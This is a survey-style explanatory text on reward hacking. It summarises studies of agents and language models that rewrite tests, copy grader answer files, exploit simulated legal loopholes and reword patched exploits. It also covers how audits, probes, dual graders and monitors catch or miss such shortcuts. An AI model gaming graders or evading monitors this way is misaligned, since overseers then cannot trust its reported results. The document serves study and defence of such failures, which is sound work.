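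The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the experimenters removed different things. Hu and colleagues removed a reward for using tools, while Verma removed a penalty for using them, along with the other three terms. In the maze, Verma's change would resemble removing the step penalty. Without discounting, C and B would then give the same return, and the agent would gain nothing by finishing sooner.

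Equal reward allowed the agent to search more but doesn't explain why it did. Verma suggests that additional searches occasionally help and rarely hurt, so the number drifts upwards unless something counteracts it. The book's separate explanation for the collapse is that a single reward leaves the agent nothing to improve once it has learned all it can from F1, whereas several unrelated rewards are unlikely to reach that point at the same time. The experiment doesn't test either idea, because it removed four terms at once.

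Verma planned to remove the reward terms one at a time, but those runs are incomplete. The run without the bonus for retrieved text ran out of memory at about step 618. Verma paused the run without the search penalty at about step 250 and had not started the run without the repetition penalty. The paused run would show whether removing the search penalty caused the excessive searching.

An earlier version of the agent had all five reward terms, but the behavioural ones counted whether or not the answer was correct. By step 1,000 it was making about one search per question, and its accuracy had fallen from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%. This suggests that, with a penalty for searching, the agent moved towards a quick route that skipped part of the work. The evidence is mixed, however, because Verma also describes the agent as having learned to search a lot.

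### A removal that changed little

In *Territory Paint Wars*, Singh (2026) removed a reward from agents playing a simple competitive game. Two agents move around a grid of 100 tiles and claim the ones they step on. An agent can also lock a tile so that its opponent can't take it. After 250 steps, the agent with more tiles wins. Each agent earns 0.1 for a tile gained, loses 0.1 for a tile lost and earns 0.5 for each new lock. At the end it receives 1 for a win or −1 for a loss.

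Singh trained one agent without the final reward for winning or losing. After 12,000 episodes, it beat a randomly moving opponent in 87.1% of games. Ten agents trained with the full reward averaged 77.1%, so removing that final reward appears to have helped.

That comparison is misleading because win rates also depended on the random seed, a number that fixes the chance events in a training run. Across the ten agents, they ranged from 55.7% to 93.9%. Singh trained the agent without the final reward using the seed that had produced the 93.9%, and its win rate was 6.8 points lower than in that run. Even this difference may be due to chance, because the 93.9% comes from only 100 games and has a margin of error of roughly 10 points.

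Removing the reward probably had so little effect because the other rewards already favoured winning. An agent that finishes with more tiles has earned more along the way, and locks protect its lead. The final reward of 1 was also small compared with the 5 to 30 that agents typically earned per episode, and with Singh's discount factor of 0.99, it was worth only 0.08 at the first step.

Every game lasts 250 steps whatever strategy the agent uses, so the experiment can't show a preference for quick routes. It could have revealed another kind of shortcut, in which the agent collected tiles and locks but still lost. The high win rate shows that this did not happen.

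### Agents that went back to honest work

Closing a loophole can have the effect the designer wants. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 language models multi-step tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Each task had an honest solution and unintended shortcuts, such as copying answers from a file meant for the grader or making up the results of an earlier step.

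Thaman then tested four ways of hardening the environment, first separately and then together.

| Change to the environment | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random variation in intermediate outputs | 5.2% |
| Checks on each step | 4.4% |
| No access to files the task does not need | 4.1% |
| Grader out of the agent's reach, with strict rules for reading its output | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

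The agents completed 83.2% of tasks before the changes and 82.8% with all four in place, a difference small enough to be chance. The success rate could have fallen by as much as 5.7 points if the agents had needed exploits to finish those tasks. It fell by only 0.4 points, so most of the agents could evidently do the work without exploits.

In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a large log. An honest solution took about eight tool calls, but o3 found a file with the answers and copied them in two calls. When Thaman removed the file, o3 solved the task honestly, which it was already able to do.

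Thaman tested trained models without training them further, so the results don't show what the models would have learned from months of training in the hardened environment. The models could respond only to what they observed during an attempt, so to change their behaviour, the measures had to make a shortcut impossible or visibly useless. Removing a file blocks a shortcut, while a stricter grader stops rewarding it. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may find shortcuts that these did not.

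The table gives total exploit rates, so it does not show whether an agent that lost one shortcut sometimes took another. Thaman's automatic rules also detect only certain kinds of exploit and could classify a new kind as honest work. A manual check of 50 runs that the rules had classified as honest found no exploits. Thaman expects hardening to become less effective as models improve, unless designers keep updating it.

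Agents sometimes learn the intended route after a repair, too. Dharna and colleagues include a first-hand account of an agent learning to play *Pokémon Red*. The designer rewarded it for reaching screens that looked new, to encourage exploration. Instead it stayed in the first town, where moving water, flowers and passers-by kept changing the picture. The designer raised the amount of change that counted as new, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map. The animations no longer earned a reward, so the agent had to travel to find new screens. Exploring now earned more reward than any other remaining route, although it took more effort than standing still.

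### When honest work is hard

Thaman also made the honest solutions harder while leaving the shortcuts as they were. The harder tasks had more data, tighter limits and more hidden checks, and a typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the second increase is too small to be conclusive on its own.

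This fits a preference for quick routes, since the shortcuts now saved more work. But longer and stricter tasks are also easier to fail, so the experiment made the intended route slower and less likely to earn the reward at the same time.

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) studied the same choice during training. They used GRPO to train two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems. A program earned a reward of 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. They deliberately gave the models permission to change the tests but did not suggest that the models use it.

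Training went through three phases:

1. For about ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but their programs failed the rewritten tests too, so they earned little.
2. For the next 15 steps or so, they mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with limited success.
3. From about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time so that any program would pass. This soon became their main strategy.

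Wu and Tang call this return to cheating after a period of honest work a "rebound". Both models showed it in all five repetitions. The loophole stayed open throughout, so the rebound was not a response to a repair. A developer who looked only at the second phase might have thought the problem had gone away.

The difference in reward explains the rebound well. Honest programs that always compile but pass the tests only one time in ten earn 0.8 on average, while a program with successfully rewritten tests earns 3.5. Wu and Tang checked this explanation by giving the models easier problems. Phi-4-mini then kept solving them honestly and never went back to cheating, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, still went back.

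The experimenters also limited how many correct solutions could influence each training update, trying limits from 50 down to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner the models went back to rewriting the tests. This comes close to removing the reward for the intended route, because correct solutions above the limit had no effect on the update. The limit did not change the length of either route, so a preference for the shorter one can't explain the effect.

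How easily the models could find a shortcut still mattered. They tried to rewrite the tests from the first step, but took about 25 steps to settle on a version that worked. Wu and Tang suggest that the models learned what a passing program looks like during the honest phase. A simpler possibility is that a few rewrites happened to succeed while most other attempts were failing, since training strongly reinforces a rare success in a group of failures, as the earlier GRPO calculation shows.

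### Repairs that led to new exploits

In a hide-and-seek experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, two teams of agents played in a simulated space with movable blocks, ramps and walls. At first the space had no edges, so the hiders picked up a wall to use as a screen and kept running away indefinitely. The researchers enclosed the play area and added a penalty for leaving it.

The teams then developed the kind of play the researchers had hoped for. Hiders blocked doorways, and seekers used ramps to climb over the barriers. Later, both teams learned to exploit flaws in the simulated physics. Seekers rode on top of boxes to get into the hiders' shelters, and hiders pushed ramps out through the enclosure walls that had ended the first exploit.

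These later exploits were probably not easy to find, because they appeared only after several rounds of ordinary strategies. They became useful once each team had learned to counter the other's usual play. This suggests that the agents adopted them because they earned more reward rather than because they were easy to find, but this explanation is uncertain because the account doesn't include how often the agents had tried these moves earlier.

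Two more exploits come from *StarCraft II*, a war game in which each agent controlled one unit of an army. The designers rewarded damage to enemy units and their shields. Some enemies' shields recharge, so the agents let the shields recover and then attacked again instead of finishing the enemies off. The agents also ran out of the area in which they had control, which was much easier than learning to fight as a team. The game's own computer player then took over their units and fought well enough to earn them the reward.

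Dharna and colleagues describe the second exploit as a result of closing the first. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers involved, dates it to the first experiments without additional rewards for intermediate progress. The second exploit may have appeared after researchers removed the damage reward, or in separate early experiments. The hide-and-seek case is better evidence because the order of events is clear.

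Neither case shows how often repairs fail. Dharna and colleagues chose their anecdotes because the behaviour was surprising, and people are less likely to report a repair that worked.

### One hundred rounds of patching

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, studied repeated repairs systematically. They built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two are based on real rules from before their known loopholes were closed. Another 20 contain planted loopholes in realistic settings, and the last 20 move those same loopholes to invented worlds.

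In each system, a 30-billion-parameter language model reads the rules and scoring method, then writes a plan for getting a high score. The researchers do not instruct it to look for loopholes. A second language model works out the plan's consequences and scores them. When a plan exploits a loophole, the researchers' program turns it into a written patch and adds that to the rules.

From then on, a plan that violates the patch earns nothing. A plan that complies earns more if it outscores other plans from the same round, and still more if it beats the best score so far. The model keeps training and can still write the forbidden plan. Each patch therefore stops rewarding a route that has already earned the agent a reward, so this experiment is the closest of these to the maze.

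Most training runs lasted ten rounds. In five systems based on real rules, the researchers extended training to 100.

| Rule system | Exploits found | Patches added | Round with the best score | Known real loopholes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 (the first) | 70% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 70% |
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 80% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 80% |
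| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 30% |

The model kept finding new exploits, but patching eventually lowered its scores. In the last round, no plans passed in four of the five systems, and 17% passed in the fifth, airline tickets.

Many of the later plans were reworded versions of old exploits. In the drug-patent and credit-card systems, the model adjusted its plans to the wording of the patches but kept the same underlying scheme. Liu and colleagues explain that many patches banned the visible form of an exploit without changing what made it profitable. A similar patch in the maze would ban the exact sequence of six moves through the gap, but the agent could take one extra step and still collect the 10.

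Speed matters little here, because every plan is a single written answer and the reward does not depend on its length. The table helps separate the size of a reward from how easy it is to find. For government purchasing, the best-scoring plan did not appear until round 50, after the model had found other exploits and lost the rewards for them. The easier exploits came first, although a higher-scoring one existed. For airline tickets, the first round produced the best score, so no later fallback scored higher. Each result comes from a single long run.

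The researchers also varied the penalties in all 32 systems based on real rules, from none to 20 times the original amounts. Larger penalties delayed the first successful exploit but had little effect on how many known loopholes the model eventually found, because penalties do little to deter a plan that avoids detection.

Limiting the variety of the model's plans had somewhat more effect. In three of the systems, the model normally found 70% of the known loopholes. That share fell to 57% when the researchers made its sampling less varied and rose to 80% when they made it more varied. One would expect this if ease of discovery matters.

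The trained model found 61% of the known loopholes in the 32 systems, while an untrained copy that saw its own growing list of patches found 43%. Training on these systems also helped with new ones. At its best, a model trained only on the real rules found over 15 percentage points more of the planted loopholes than models trained directly on the systems that contained them. Repeated patching may therefore help a model learn to find the next loophole.

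In the drug-patent system, the order of the exploits partly matched history. The model's first patch resembled a limit that the US Congress set in 2003 on how often a patent lawsuit could delay a generic drug. Later patches resembled restrictions on paying competitors to stay off the market, a practice the Supreme Court opened to legal challenge in 2013, and then reforms that Congress had not passed as of 2026. Liu and colleagues call this chronological order a tendency rather than a guarantee.

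All of this took place in a simulation where a language model decided what each plan would achieve. Human checkers accepted about 90% of its judgements about which actions a plan involved. Real institutions can also respond in ways the simulation leaves out, such as by investigating a suspicious scheme before anyone has written a rule against it. But the basic pattern does not depend on legal language, since it also appeared in the masking runs on maths problems.

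## How can a shortcut be detected?

After the designer removes the reward for route A, an agent that walks round the wall and an agent that cuts through the gap both receive 10, so the designer cannot tell from a record of rewards which route the agent has settled on. Discounted returns would be more misleading, because the shortcut, C, has the higher return and would look like better performance.

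Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, proved a more general result about language models that train against an automatic grader. Their grader accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones. If it accepts a share p of all answers, and a share q of the accepted answers are wrong, then

share of answers that are correct = p × (1 − q)

Training raises p, the share of answers that earn reward, but q, the share of those rewarded answers that are wrong, can rise or fall. If p rises from 50% to 90% while q rises from 10% to 60%, the share of all answers that are correct falls from 45% to 36%, even though the average reward rises by 80%.

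A fuller training record does not solve the problem. Suppose the record contains every question, answer and grade, along with the internal quantities of the training process. Now compare a case where every accepted answer is correct with one where some are wrong. If the grader gives the same marks in both, training proceeds identically and produces the same record. Any test that uses only that record must therefore flag both cases equally often.

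A complete log of the agent's moves in the maze would include every trip through the gap, but it would look the same if the designer had built the gap on purpose. Detecting a shortcut therefore needs at least one fact from outside the training process, namely what the designer required. Moya and colleagues use "audit" to mean a check that supplies such a fact by establishing whether an accepted answer is correct.

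### A route audit for the maze

For each test episode, the designer of the maze could log the route, the number of steps to completion and the result of a check that is independent of the grader, because the grader rewards both routes alike. A sensor at the far end of the wall would work, since an agent that takes the gap never passes it. The designer pauses learning during the test so that the results describe a single policy, and uses the same starting points before and after the change.

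The counts below are invented. Each column covers 1,000 test episodes.

| | Before the change | After the change and further training |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes that earn 10 | 980 | 980 |
| Through route A | 955 | 0 |
| Through route C | 20 | 950 |
| Through route B | 5 | 30 |
| Episodes without a reward | 20 | 20 |
| Average steps in rewarded episodes | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| Episodes that meet the designer's requirements | 960 | 30 |

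The success rate stays at 98%, while the share of episodes that go through C rises from 2% to 95%. The share of episodes in which the agent does what the designer wanted falls from 96% to 3%.

Completion time is an easy first check for a shortcut. The agent became slower, as the designer expected, but its average of 6.4 steps was too low for it to have mostly used the intended route, which takes 20. This check works only if the designer knows roughly how long the task takes when done as intended.

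The first column also shows that the agent was already using the gap occasionally while A was still rewarded. Researchers get the same kind of information by measuring exposure before training.

If a person has to watch each episode, the number they need to watch depends on how often C occurs. If C occurs in 2% of episodes, the designer must watch 149 randomly chosen episodes for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it occurs in 95% of episodes, watching one is usually enough.

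*Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a 35-billion-parameter language model, describes an audit of complete attempts. Automatic detectors first look for tampering and for warning signs such as an unusually high reward for little work. The latest audit covered 4,352 attempts and confirmed four hacks. All four came from repeated attempts at the same task, which suggests a fault in that task. The overall rate of less than 0.1% does not show this, so it helps to count results by task as well.

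Sometimes an independent count, such as the number of levels completed, can reveal a shortcut that isn't visible from the score alone. In the Atari game *Kangaroo*, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks that scored well on this game but did not complete its levels.

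### Changing the game to see what fails

An audit can check only requirements that somebody has thought of. Another approach is to alter the environment and see whether the agent still succeeds.

Delfosse and colleagues found an early example in *Pong*, a simple Atari game in which each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. They built an agent whose decisions people could read. It turned the picture into a list of objects, calculated relations such as distances, and chose its move with a decision tree. They found that the tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and partly ignored the ball.

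The agent could use the opponent's paddle to track the ball because the computer opponent follows the ball with a slight delay. The heights of the ball and paddle were more than 99% correlated. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it playing, the agent's score fell to the level of random play. Ordinary neural networks trained on the same game failed in the same way.

Importance maps, a common tool for inspecting networks, highlight the parts of a picture that influence a decision. They had not revealed the shortcut because they marked the ball and both paddles, which is what a good player would look at. The researchers fixed the readable agent simply by removing the opponent from its list of objects, after which it could play both versions.

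An agent that watches the wrong paddle still wins its points within the rules, so it is not taking a shortcut in the sense used here. Researchers often use "shortcut learning" for any decision rule that works only while some coincidence lasts. Neither problem shows in the score during training, but a change to the environment can expose either one.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a test suite called HackAtari. It contains more than 224 variations of 33 Atari games, made by changing values in a game's memory while it runs. In one variation of *Pong*, the opponent stands still whenever the ball is moving towards the agent. In one variation of *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, all the cars stand still.

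Most of the variations make the game easier. The test depends on this because added difficulty could explain an agent's failure on a harder game. An agent that fails on an easier game probably never learned the skill that its score on the original game suggested.

To confirm that the variations were easier, the researchers tested about 130 people on 15 games. Each person practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and one variation for 15 minutes each. People improved on 13 of the 15 variations. They did slightly worse in *Bank Heist* and clearly worse in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the maze layout had changed.

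The agents did much worse on most variations. Even IMPALA, the type of deep agent that held up best, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games. Agents that work from a list of objects coped better with colour changes but still failed on most rule changes. The readable agents from the *Pong* experiment did best in this group, losing less than 30% of their performance on nine games.

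A drop in score shows that the agent's skill is narrow but does not identify the cause. A network trained without stationary cars may fail simply because the picture is new. The *Pong* variation is more informative because it changes only what the researchers already suspected. Wang and colleagues got similarly specific answers about their card-game agent by reversing one rule change at a time. HackAtari also has no common scale of difficulty, so drops in score are hard to compare between games.

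Its successor, *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), removes some technical limits by rewriting more than 45 Atari games from the ground up, so that researchers can edit the rules directly. They can move the ladders in *Kangaroo*, which the older method could not do, or penalise the agent for punching. In tests on 15 games, agents trained with PPO on the originals usually did worse on the modified versions and rarely did better.

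These tests used frozen agents. But an agent can complete 100 million training steps in *JAXtari* in under an hour on a single graphics processor, so an experimenter could remove the reward for one route, let the agent continue training and see where it goes.

### How an agent's own habits create false cues

In *Pong*, the game's designers created the coincidence between paddle and ball. An agent can also create a coincidence by always behaving the same way, which is the policy confounding mentioned earlier. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) named this effect in *Bad Habits* and demonstrated it in small mazes.

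In the first maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must reach the goal of the same colour at the other end. The matching goal gives a reward of 1, the other goal gives −1, and each step gives −0.1. The agent always has access to its position and can remember the signal.

At first, the agent needs to remember the signal. After some training, it always takes the upper path when the signal is green and the lower path when the signal is purple. From then on, its position reveals what the signal was, so it can forget the signal without losing any reward.

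The researchers then added a patch of ice that pushed the agent from one path to the other. An agent trained with PPO could no longer reliably choose the correct goal because it read the signal from its new position.

The formal definition of policy confounding compares two situations. If the agent reaches the green goal by its usual path, the reward is always 1. If an experimenter puts the agent there regardless of the signal, the reward may be 1 or −1. Policy confounding occurs when the agent's simplified view of the world gives different predictions in the two situations.

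The timing makes the effect easy to miss. In all three mazes the researchers tried, PPO's results on the altered maze at first rose along with its results on the original. With more training, its results on the altered maze fell as the agent committed to one path, while its results on the original stayed high.

A wider range of experience helps prevent the decline. The researchers also trained agents with DQN, a method that learns from a replay buffer. DQN handled the ice well with 100,000 stored steps, because the buffer still held attempts from before the habit formed, but it too declined with only 10,000. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones prevented the decline in the ice maze, but random actions were not enough in another maze, where the agent had to fetch a key before opening a door. *Breaking Habits* (2025), a follow-up to this work, cites five other studies with evidence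 of the effect.

An audit should therefore include test episodes that start in unusual places. An agent that took route B in every ordinary episode might still go through the gap if an episode started next to it. The maze designer could start some episodes beside the gap and others halfway along the long corridor.

In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning came to choose tools based on superficial features of the prompt instead of what the task needed. The effect grew as the correlation between feature and task became stronger, and it largely disappeared when the correlation was below about 80%. A designer who knows of such a feature can test whether an agent relies on it by changing the feature while keeping the task the same.

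### Reading a route before the agent takes it

All these tests observe what the agent does. With access to the network's internal signals, researchers can sometimes see where it intends to go.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays *Sokoban*, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to finish. The agent was model-free, so nobody had built planning into it.

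The researchers trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the network's signals. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it again and from which side. Another predicted whether a box would leave the square and in which direction. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, so the network evidently held this information. Together, the predictions formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, which gave the network more time to compute.

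To test whether the agent used these plans, the researchers edited them. They designed levels with a short and a long path to the same place, where the agent normally took the short one. They then added the signal for "never step here" to the squares of the short path, and a signal for the right direction to the first square of the long path.

Editing any one of the network's three layers made the agent take the long way in 90% to 99% of levels, compared with 28% to 34% for random edits of similar strength. In levels where the choice was about a box's path, the edits worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random ones.

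With a probe like this, the designer of the three-route maze could learn before the agent moved that its plan included the gap. The designer would still have to choose in advance what the probe predicts, such as a visit to a particular square. The experiment shows that researchers can read and redirect a planned route, but it doesn't show that a probe can tell a shortcut from a legitimate fast route, because the short paths in *Sokoban* were legitimate. This network's plans are probably easier to read than a language model's because it keeps a separate set of signals for each square of the board.

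### Planting a shortcut on purpose

Language-model agents work with text, files and programs, so nobody can list every route they might take. Researchers can instead plant a shortcut and count how often agents take it.

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, planted shortcuts in data. An agent has to write a program that makes predictions from a table, and it can check its score on a public test set as often as it likes. Each of the three tasks has a flaw that can raise the public score but does not exist in a second, hidden test set:

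- In the first task, records from the same source appear in both the training data and the public test.
- In the second, the public test contains near-copies of training records.
- In the third, the answers are coin flips, so an honest program can't do better than 50%.

Seven agents each completed 180 runs. Two language models judged whether the final program relied on the flaw, and they agreed on 93.6% of runs. On average, they classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% in the first task, 72.5% in the second and 16.3% in the third. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8%.

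The difference between public and hidden scores supports these verdicts. In the first two tasks, the median increase in prediction error on the hidden set was about 1.0 for runs judged to be hacking and 0.01 for the others. The judges had seen the hidden scores, though, so this is not independent confirmation. A small difference is weak evidence of hacking, since about 70% of the runs judged honest also did slightly worse on the hidden set.

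Some of the rates need careful interpretation. Kimi's was low partly because 99 of its 178 judged runs recorded no experiments. Among the other 79, the rate was 46.8%. In the coin-flip task, agents often used the forbidden test answers to compare candidate programs. The judges were instructed not to count this if the final program did not contain the leak and scored near chance on the hidden set. The rate would have been higher if they had judged what the agents did during the run instead of the result.

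In half the runs, the agents were told to get the best score but not that the program had to work for new sources. Using what is known about a familiar source is a normal method if the program will only ever handle familiar ones. In the other half, the agents were explicitly warned against this kind of overlap. The rate was 54.0% with the warning and 60.2% without it. The 54.0% figure is safer to quote because those agents had been told the requirement.

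Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, detected cheating without judges. They gave agents playing text-based games such as *Wordle* and *Battleship* access to a simulated file system where they had planted opportunities to cheat. A fixed rule flags the agent whenever it uses one. They tested 12 models in sessions of three games and measured the share of sessions with at least one flag.

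| Planted opportunity | Number of games | Average share of sessions flagged | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden file with the answer | 13 | 12.7% | 0% to 56.3% |
| A flaw in the game's code | 5 | 34.8% | 8% to 50% |
| A file with the opponent's private instructions | 8 | 17.5% | 0% to 60% |
| A way to add text to what the opponent reads | 8 | 3.8% | 0% to 31.4% |

A model's result on one kind of shortcut does little to predict its results on others. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden answer file but exploited the flawed code in 28% of sessions. Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited the flawed code least often but interfered with the opponent far more often than any other model. A test with a single planted shortcut could therefore make almost any of these models look safe.

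The length of the test also matters. In sessions of ten *Wordle* games, the three models that cheated would often play several games before they first used the hidden answer. After that, they nearly always used it again. A one-game test would have missed much of this cheating.

People applying the fixed rule will agree on what the agent did, but they may still disagree about why. Roth and colleagues note that an agent may open a file out of curiosity, and that a weak model may trigger the flawed code by accident. They regard repetition as evidence of intent, along with written reasoning in which models acknowledge the rules before breaking them. The main instructions did not forbid reading other files. When the researchers explicitly banned this in a separate experiment, the rates fell, but not to zero.

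Neither test can detect a shortcut that nobody planted. Both also measured models from 2026 or earlier that newer ones have since overtaken, so the rates may not apply to current systems. Designers can still use the tests to check their other detectors against a known answer, because a monitor that misses a planted shortcut will probably also miss a natural one.

### Comparing two graders

Another way to detect shortcuts, without planting them, is to score the same work with two graders, including one that a shortcut cannot satisfy.

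Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, applied it to logic puzzles about trains. The model is given descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and has to find a rule such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The first grader checks only whether the answer sorts the given trains correctly. A model can pass this check by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding any rule.

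The second grader renames every train and car, leaves everything else unchanged and marks the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of names fails because those names no longer appear. The researchers count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the first grader and fails the second.

The hardest of the four levels had 250 puzzles. The last column combines each model's shortcuts and genuine solutions, which is the pass rate the first grader alone would have reported.

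| Model | Genuine solutions | Shortcuts | Pass rate with the first grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 68% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 1% |

With only the first grader, GPT-5 nano would have come top of this table. It solved almost none of the puzzles.

Helff and colleagues link the behaviour to reinforcement learning with automatic graders, because none of the models without such training produced shortcuts. The comparison is suggestive, but two OLMo models that had the training produced none either, and the researchers had to presume how the closed models were trained. The researchers got stronger evidence by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, one with each grader. In the copy trained with the first grader, the two scores rose together until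 about step 250. After that, the first grader's score kept rising while the second's levelled off, and the difference reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the other copy, the two scores stayed together throughout.

The same comparison would work in the maze. The designer makes a copy of the maze with the gap closed and replays the agent's recorded moves in both versions. A walk along B reaches the far door in both, while a walk along C hits the wall where the gap was closed. This test needs only the agent's moves and the final result, whereas the route audit also needs a record of where the agent went.

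Finding a change that affects only the shortcut is difficult. Renaming the trains works because the rule doesn't depend on their names. The maze's designer can close the gap only after discovering it. A shortcut that still works after the change also passes both graders. If the wall had a second gap that the designer hadn't noticed, an agent that walked through it would succeed in both copies.

### False alarms

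A correct answer can fail the stricter grader for reasons unrelated to any shortcut. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) therefore confirms a hack in a programming task only if three things are true:

- The program contains one of three known ways of manipulating the tests.
- It passes the lenient grader.
- It fails the strict one.

Each condition covers a weakness in the others, because the suspicious code might never run, or the program might have been correct without it. However, the rule misses any method that isn't on the list.

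Comparing two graders also misses an agent that takes a shortcut but does the work properly as well. *hacktrace* (2026), a study of an 8-billion-parameter coding model, records attempted shortcuts separately from successful exploits. In 150 attempts, the model took a shortcut and still passed the hidden tests, so a comparison of two graders would have classified all of them as honest. Nearly all of these programs treated the visible examples as special cases but also contained a method that solved the hidden ones.

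An agent may change the test files and still submit a correct solution. Whether this should count as a shortcut depends on what the designer required. If the designer required only a correct result, nothing went wrong. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) takes the stricter view and counts any change to the test files as hacking, even when the solution is correct. The researchers fixed that definition before they analysed the results, so they could not adjust it to fit what the agents had done.

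A monitor that reads a model's instructions can raise a false alarm when the model doesn't follow an instruction to hack. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), a program rewrites a model's instructions to raise its score, and a monitor flags instructions that describe a hack. In two of three settings, the monitor wrongly flagged about 5% of the instructions that led to little or no hacking. In the third, it flagged 30 of 56 such instructions. Most of those 30 did contain directions to hack, but the model did not reliably follow them.

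The share of alarms that are false also depends on how common the shortcut is. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of trips through the gap and wrongly flags 5% of other episodes. With the invented counts from before the change, it would flag 18 real cases and raise 49 false alarms, so nearly three quarters of its alarms would be false. After the change, it would flag 855 real cases and raise two or three false alarms, so almost all its alarms would be correct. Alarms raised while the shortcut is still rare therefore need a second check before anyone acts on them.

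Speed is an especially common cause of false alarms. Suppose the agent finds a side passage that leads round the wall in 12 steps, while the intended route takes 20. The designer's time check flags the run as too fast. But the sensor at the end of the wall shows that the agent did go round, so it has found a faster route without skipping anything.

That verdict is possible only because the designer had stated the requirement and could check it. If the designer had written only "take the long corridor", it would be unclear whether the agent had to use the corridor itself or just go round the wall. Shen's tasks come with certified examples of violations that earn reward, but most real tasks have no such examples to check against.

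Sometimes the grader is at fault. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using separate language-model judges to review how its coding tasks were graded. The judges checked whether successful solutions had exploited gaps in the tests, and whether the hidden tests required anything that the task description did not support. An agent that fails a test because of an unsupported requirement has not violated the task description, so the designer should correct the test before drawing conclusions about the agent.

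## How can rewards be designed so that a shortcut does not pay?

After route A loses its reward, the designer of the example maze wants the agent to walk round the wall (B), but going through the gap in the wall (C) has a higher discounted return. The designer can change this by reducing the reward for C. With a discount factor of 0.95, C stops being the best route when its completion reward falls below about 4.88, which requires a penalty of more than about 5.12. A penalty of 5 would halve the reward for C, but C would still be the best route.

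The minimum penalty depends on the training setup and where the agent receives it. Suppose the agent crosses the gap on its third step.

| Training set-up | Penalty at which B equals C |
|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.95, penalty on completion | 5.12 |
| Discount factor 0.95, penalty at the gap | 4.39 |
| Discount factor 0.99, penalty on completion | 1.31 |
| No discounting, cost of 0.2 per step | 2.80 |
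| Neither | 0 |

A penalty of 2 that prevents the shortcut at a discount factor of 0.99 would no longer prevent it if the designer lowered the factor to 0.95.

The designer also has to detect the shortcut. The penalty on completion must exceed 10.2 if a monitor catches half the trips through the gap, and 51 if it catches a tenth. If it catches none, no penalty will deter the shortcut. False alarms also raise the required penalty because they reduce the reward for B. With a monitor that catches 90% of trips and wrongly flags 5% of other episodes, the penalty must exceed 5.85.

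### Training with a penalty for violations

Shen states the general rule. If every attempt that breaks a requirement loses the same amount λ, the best policy keeps to the requirements exactly when

λ > best reward outside the requirements − best reward within them

To apply this rule, a designer needs to know both maximums, and the first must account for shortcuts that nobody has found yet. Shen avoided this problem by building tasks in which a program can check the rewards.

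Each task starts as a small program that defines what every action does, how work earns reward and which requirements apply. A language model turns this into a workplace task with instructions and tools. In the API task, for example, the agent completes jobs by computing locally or by sending requests to an outside service, up to an authorised limit. The program keeps the full history of requests, so the agent cannot reset the count by switching accounts or lower it with a billing credit.

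Before accepting a task, Shen's software runs two reference attempts with the same tools the agent will have. One must reach the goal while meeting the requirements. The other must break a requirement and earn more reward than a certified upper limit on what any compliant attempt could earn. Shen counts an agent's violation as "profitable" only if its reward exceeds this limit, which separates shortcuts from rule-breaking that gains nothing.

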